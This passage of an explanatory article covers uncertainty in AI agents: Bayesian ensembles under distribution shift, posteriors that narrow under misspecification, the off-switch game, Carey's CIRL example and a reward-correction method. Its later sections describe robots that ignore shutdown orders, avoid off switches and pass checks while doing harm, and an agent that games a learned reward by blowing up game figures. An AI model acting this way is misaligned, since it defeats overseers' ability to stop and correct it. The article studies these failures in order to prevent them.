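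The newest of these studies gives the first view more support. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, trained two kinds of neural network to recognise sleep stages in recordings from mice. They compared nine approximately Bayesian methods on similar mice and on five shifted datasets, which came from other laboratories, from mice with different genes or from rats. Most methods helped a little on familiar data and considerably more under shift. The table shows agreement with human scorers for three of the approaches, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

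| Method | U-Sleep, familiar | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6 | 72.1 | 90.1 | 73.8 |
| Ensemble of ten | 91.6 | 79.5 | 91.1 | 76.3 |
| Ensemble of ten, each averaged over late training | 91.9 | 79.3 | 91.8 | 72.7 |

The ordinary ensemble beat the single network in every column. The averaged ensemble was the best of the three on familiar data, so a researcher who looked only at that data would have chosen it, even though it did slightly worse than the single network under shift with the second type of network.

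These findings do not contradict those of Izmailov and colleagues, because none of the nine methods approximates the posterior as closely as HMC does. Sørensen and colleagues consider it unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging reliably helps under shift. They also found that uncertainty can be useful for one purpose and not another. An older sleep-scoring program was the best at recognising shifted recordings, but its sleep-stage probabilities for those recordings were much worse than a single neural network's.

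### Growing confident in a wrong answer

The Bayesian networks failed because the evidence never narrowed some parts of the posterior. Misspecification causes the opposite problem, where the posterior narrows around a false answer. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so if they are all false, the probability moves to whichever predicts the evidence least badly. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that averaging models by their probabilities is optimal only if the true model is among them.

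Suppose Alice always flies by day when she travels for work and always takes a red-eye when she goes on holiday. Her assistant does not know about this distinction. It considers only two possibilities, equally likely at first, which are that she chooses daytime flights 60% of the time or 30% of the time. After 50 work trips and 50 holidays, the ratio of the two probabilities is

(0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ ≈ 800

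The assistant is now 99.9% sure of the 60% figure, which is wrong for both kinds of trip. A calibration check on these 100 trips would show only a small error, because the assistant predicts 60% daytime flights and the actual share is 50%. If Alice then travels only for work, the share rises to 100% and the error grows from 10 to 40 percentage points. More trips with the original mix would only have made the assistant more certain. The agent that Mindermann and colleagues restricted to weighted sums failed in the same way.

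### The off-switch game

In AI alignment, part of the dispute is whether an uncertain agent will let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that can take an action worth U to a human but does not know U. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human, who knows U, to allow it or switch the robot off.

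Suppose the robot believes that U is +3 with probability 60% and −2 with probability 40%. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, because a rational human will stop the action if it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

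The robot cannot always trust people to be rational, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out. Suppose the human allows 82% of good actions and 27% of bad ones. Waiting is then worth about 1.26, still more than acting. But if the robot is overconfident and gives U = +3 a probability of 95%, it calculates 2.75 for acting and 2.31 for waiting, so it acts without waiting for the human. If the true probability is 60%, the human loses 0.26 on average by this.

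For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula:

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot)

S measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises. The robot has more reason to wait if it is very unsure and the human's decisions depend strongly on U, and less if the human often overrules it without good cause. For example, a self-driving car should not let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch if the human is not fully rational.

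Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the effect of making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. The robot received a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. Greater uncertainty made it more willing to wait, but it was most valuable when the variance of its belief equalled that of the correct posterior. The loss from excessive uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. This result supports the first view, although the simulated customers came from the same distribution that the designer used as a prior.

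A robot can have a correct belief and still be unsure of the human's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a human whose best action for her true goal is also a best action for another goal. Suppose the true goal has only this one best action, the other goal has two, and both goals are equally likely at first. If a perfectly rational human takes the shared action, the probability of her true goal rises only to 2/3, and more exact inference would not raise it further.

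### A sign error in the reward

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot pursues a reward that only the human knows. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how an error in the robot's belief can remove its reason to defer. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot is still unsure about θ, but it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

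If the human orders this robot to shut down, it carries on, because every reward it considers possible makes continuing worth more than 0, the value of shutting down. It can attribute the order to the occasional mistakes it expects from humans. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which averages out to a loss of 2.5 per game. She can never gain more than 2, so her expected result is negative whatever orders she gives.

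Carey's example is consistent with the theorem about rational humans, which guarantees a strict incentive to wait only if the robot believes the action could be harmful. The faulty robot has plenty of uncertainty, but not about whether the action could be harmful.

Programming the robot always to obey a shutdown order helps in the simplest version of the game, where the human can then earn 0.9 on average. But if another route avoids the point where she can give the order, the faulty robot will take it. Carey also considered rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is too large, robots without the fault shut down too. If it exactly matches what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, a tiny benefit from avoiding the shutdown switch is enough to make the robot avoid it.

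Checking for misspecification can also fail. One proposed check has the robot follow orders for a while and defer permanently if its model predicts them badly. Carey imagines a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the check and then always performs the bad action. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains errors.

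Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50 for illustration, so the example is not evidence of how often such failures would happen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the effects of misspecification to future work.

### Correcting the reward after deployment

If designers cannot be sure of an agent's belief about its reward before deployment, the agent could keep revising that belief afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues, whose algorithm produced two candidate rewards for CoinRun, treat this revision as part of *value generalisation*, the problem of extending a reward from labelled situations to new ones.

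Armstrong has since illustrated the idea with a game in which small figures have to leave the screen on the right. The player can drill through obstacles or blow up the leading figure, which also kills any others nearby. A yellow bar at the top grows whenever a figure escapes, and a large yellow frowning face appears after each explosion. A reward model trained on human play was almost perfect on similar play, but it had mostly learned to respond to the bar's growth. The model scored the frowning face even higher, because it covered the bar in yellow. An agent trained on this reward therefore blew up all the figures.

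The agent needed no new labels to detect that something was wrong. A classifier could almost immediately distinguish the situations the agent now found most rewarding from those that people had labelled as rewarding. The agent then trained a second reward model that treated the suspicious situations as unrewarding. When it planned using the lower of the two rewards, it saved nearly all the figures. Planning with their average gave unstable results, because one reward favoured explosions and the other rescues.

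This method uses the new environment as evidence, so it does not need a correct belief at the start. But a situation can also look unfamiliar because the agent has found a better way to earn the true reward, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. Armstrong suggests that the agent could show a human examples of both kinds and ask. The agent also discovered its error by blowing up figures in a game, and this way of learning would be unacceptable if the first mistake did serious harm.

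Asking a human only helps if the agent interprets the answers correctly. Suppose an agent considers two rewards equally likely and believes that each answer has an independent 99% chance of being right. If the human misunderstands the question and gives the same wrong answer three times, the agent's odds for the wrong reward rise to 99³, or nearly a million to one. An agent like Carey's faulty robot makes the opposite error and dismisses correct feedback as a mistake. Correction after deployment therefore needs a sound model of the feedback, just as learning in training does.

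### An experiment that could separate the two views

Calibration studies usually do not measure what an agent gains or loses by acting on its belief, and many studies of agents' behaviour do not measure calibration. An experiment could separate the two views by reporting the same agents' calibration on both training and test data, along with their test regret.

Suppose researchers make the inference more exact while keeping the prior and the planner the same. If all three measures improve, this supports the first view. If calibration improves in training but gets worse in the test, the prior or the set of candidates is probably unsuitable for the new environment, as with the corner pixels. If calibration improves in both but regret does not, the problem is more likely how the agent acts on its belief. Testing each belief with both an average-reward planner and a cautious one would help check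 this.

Simulated designers would make such an experiment feasible, because researchers could give each of them a known true reward. If the candidate rewards form a finite list, the agent can compute its posterior exactly, as in the flight-shopping experiments. Some true rewards should come from a distribution other than the agent's prior, and some should lie outside the list, because the theorem by Ghosh and colleagues already predicts the result when they all come from the prior. Some test environments should contain features absent from training.

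The choice of calibration measure matters too. If 30% of unfamiliar terrains are harmful, an agent that gives each of them a 30% chance of being harmful is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell lava from gold. To avoid rewarding such predictions, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on measures like the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). This agent would score 0.21, while one that always knew the answer would score 0.

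No published study of reward uncertainty appears to have reported all three measurements together. Mindermann and colleagues came close, but they reported entropy instead of calibration alongside test regret.
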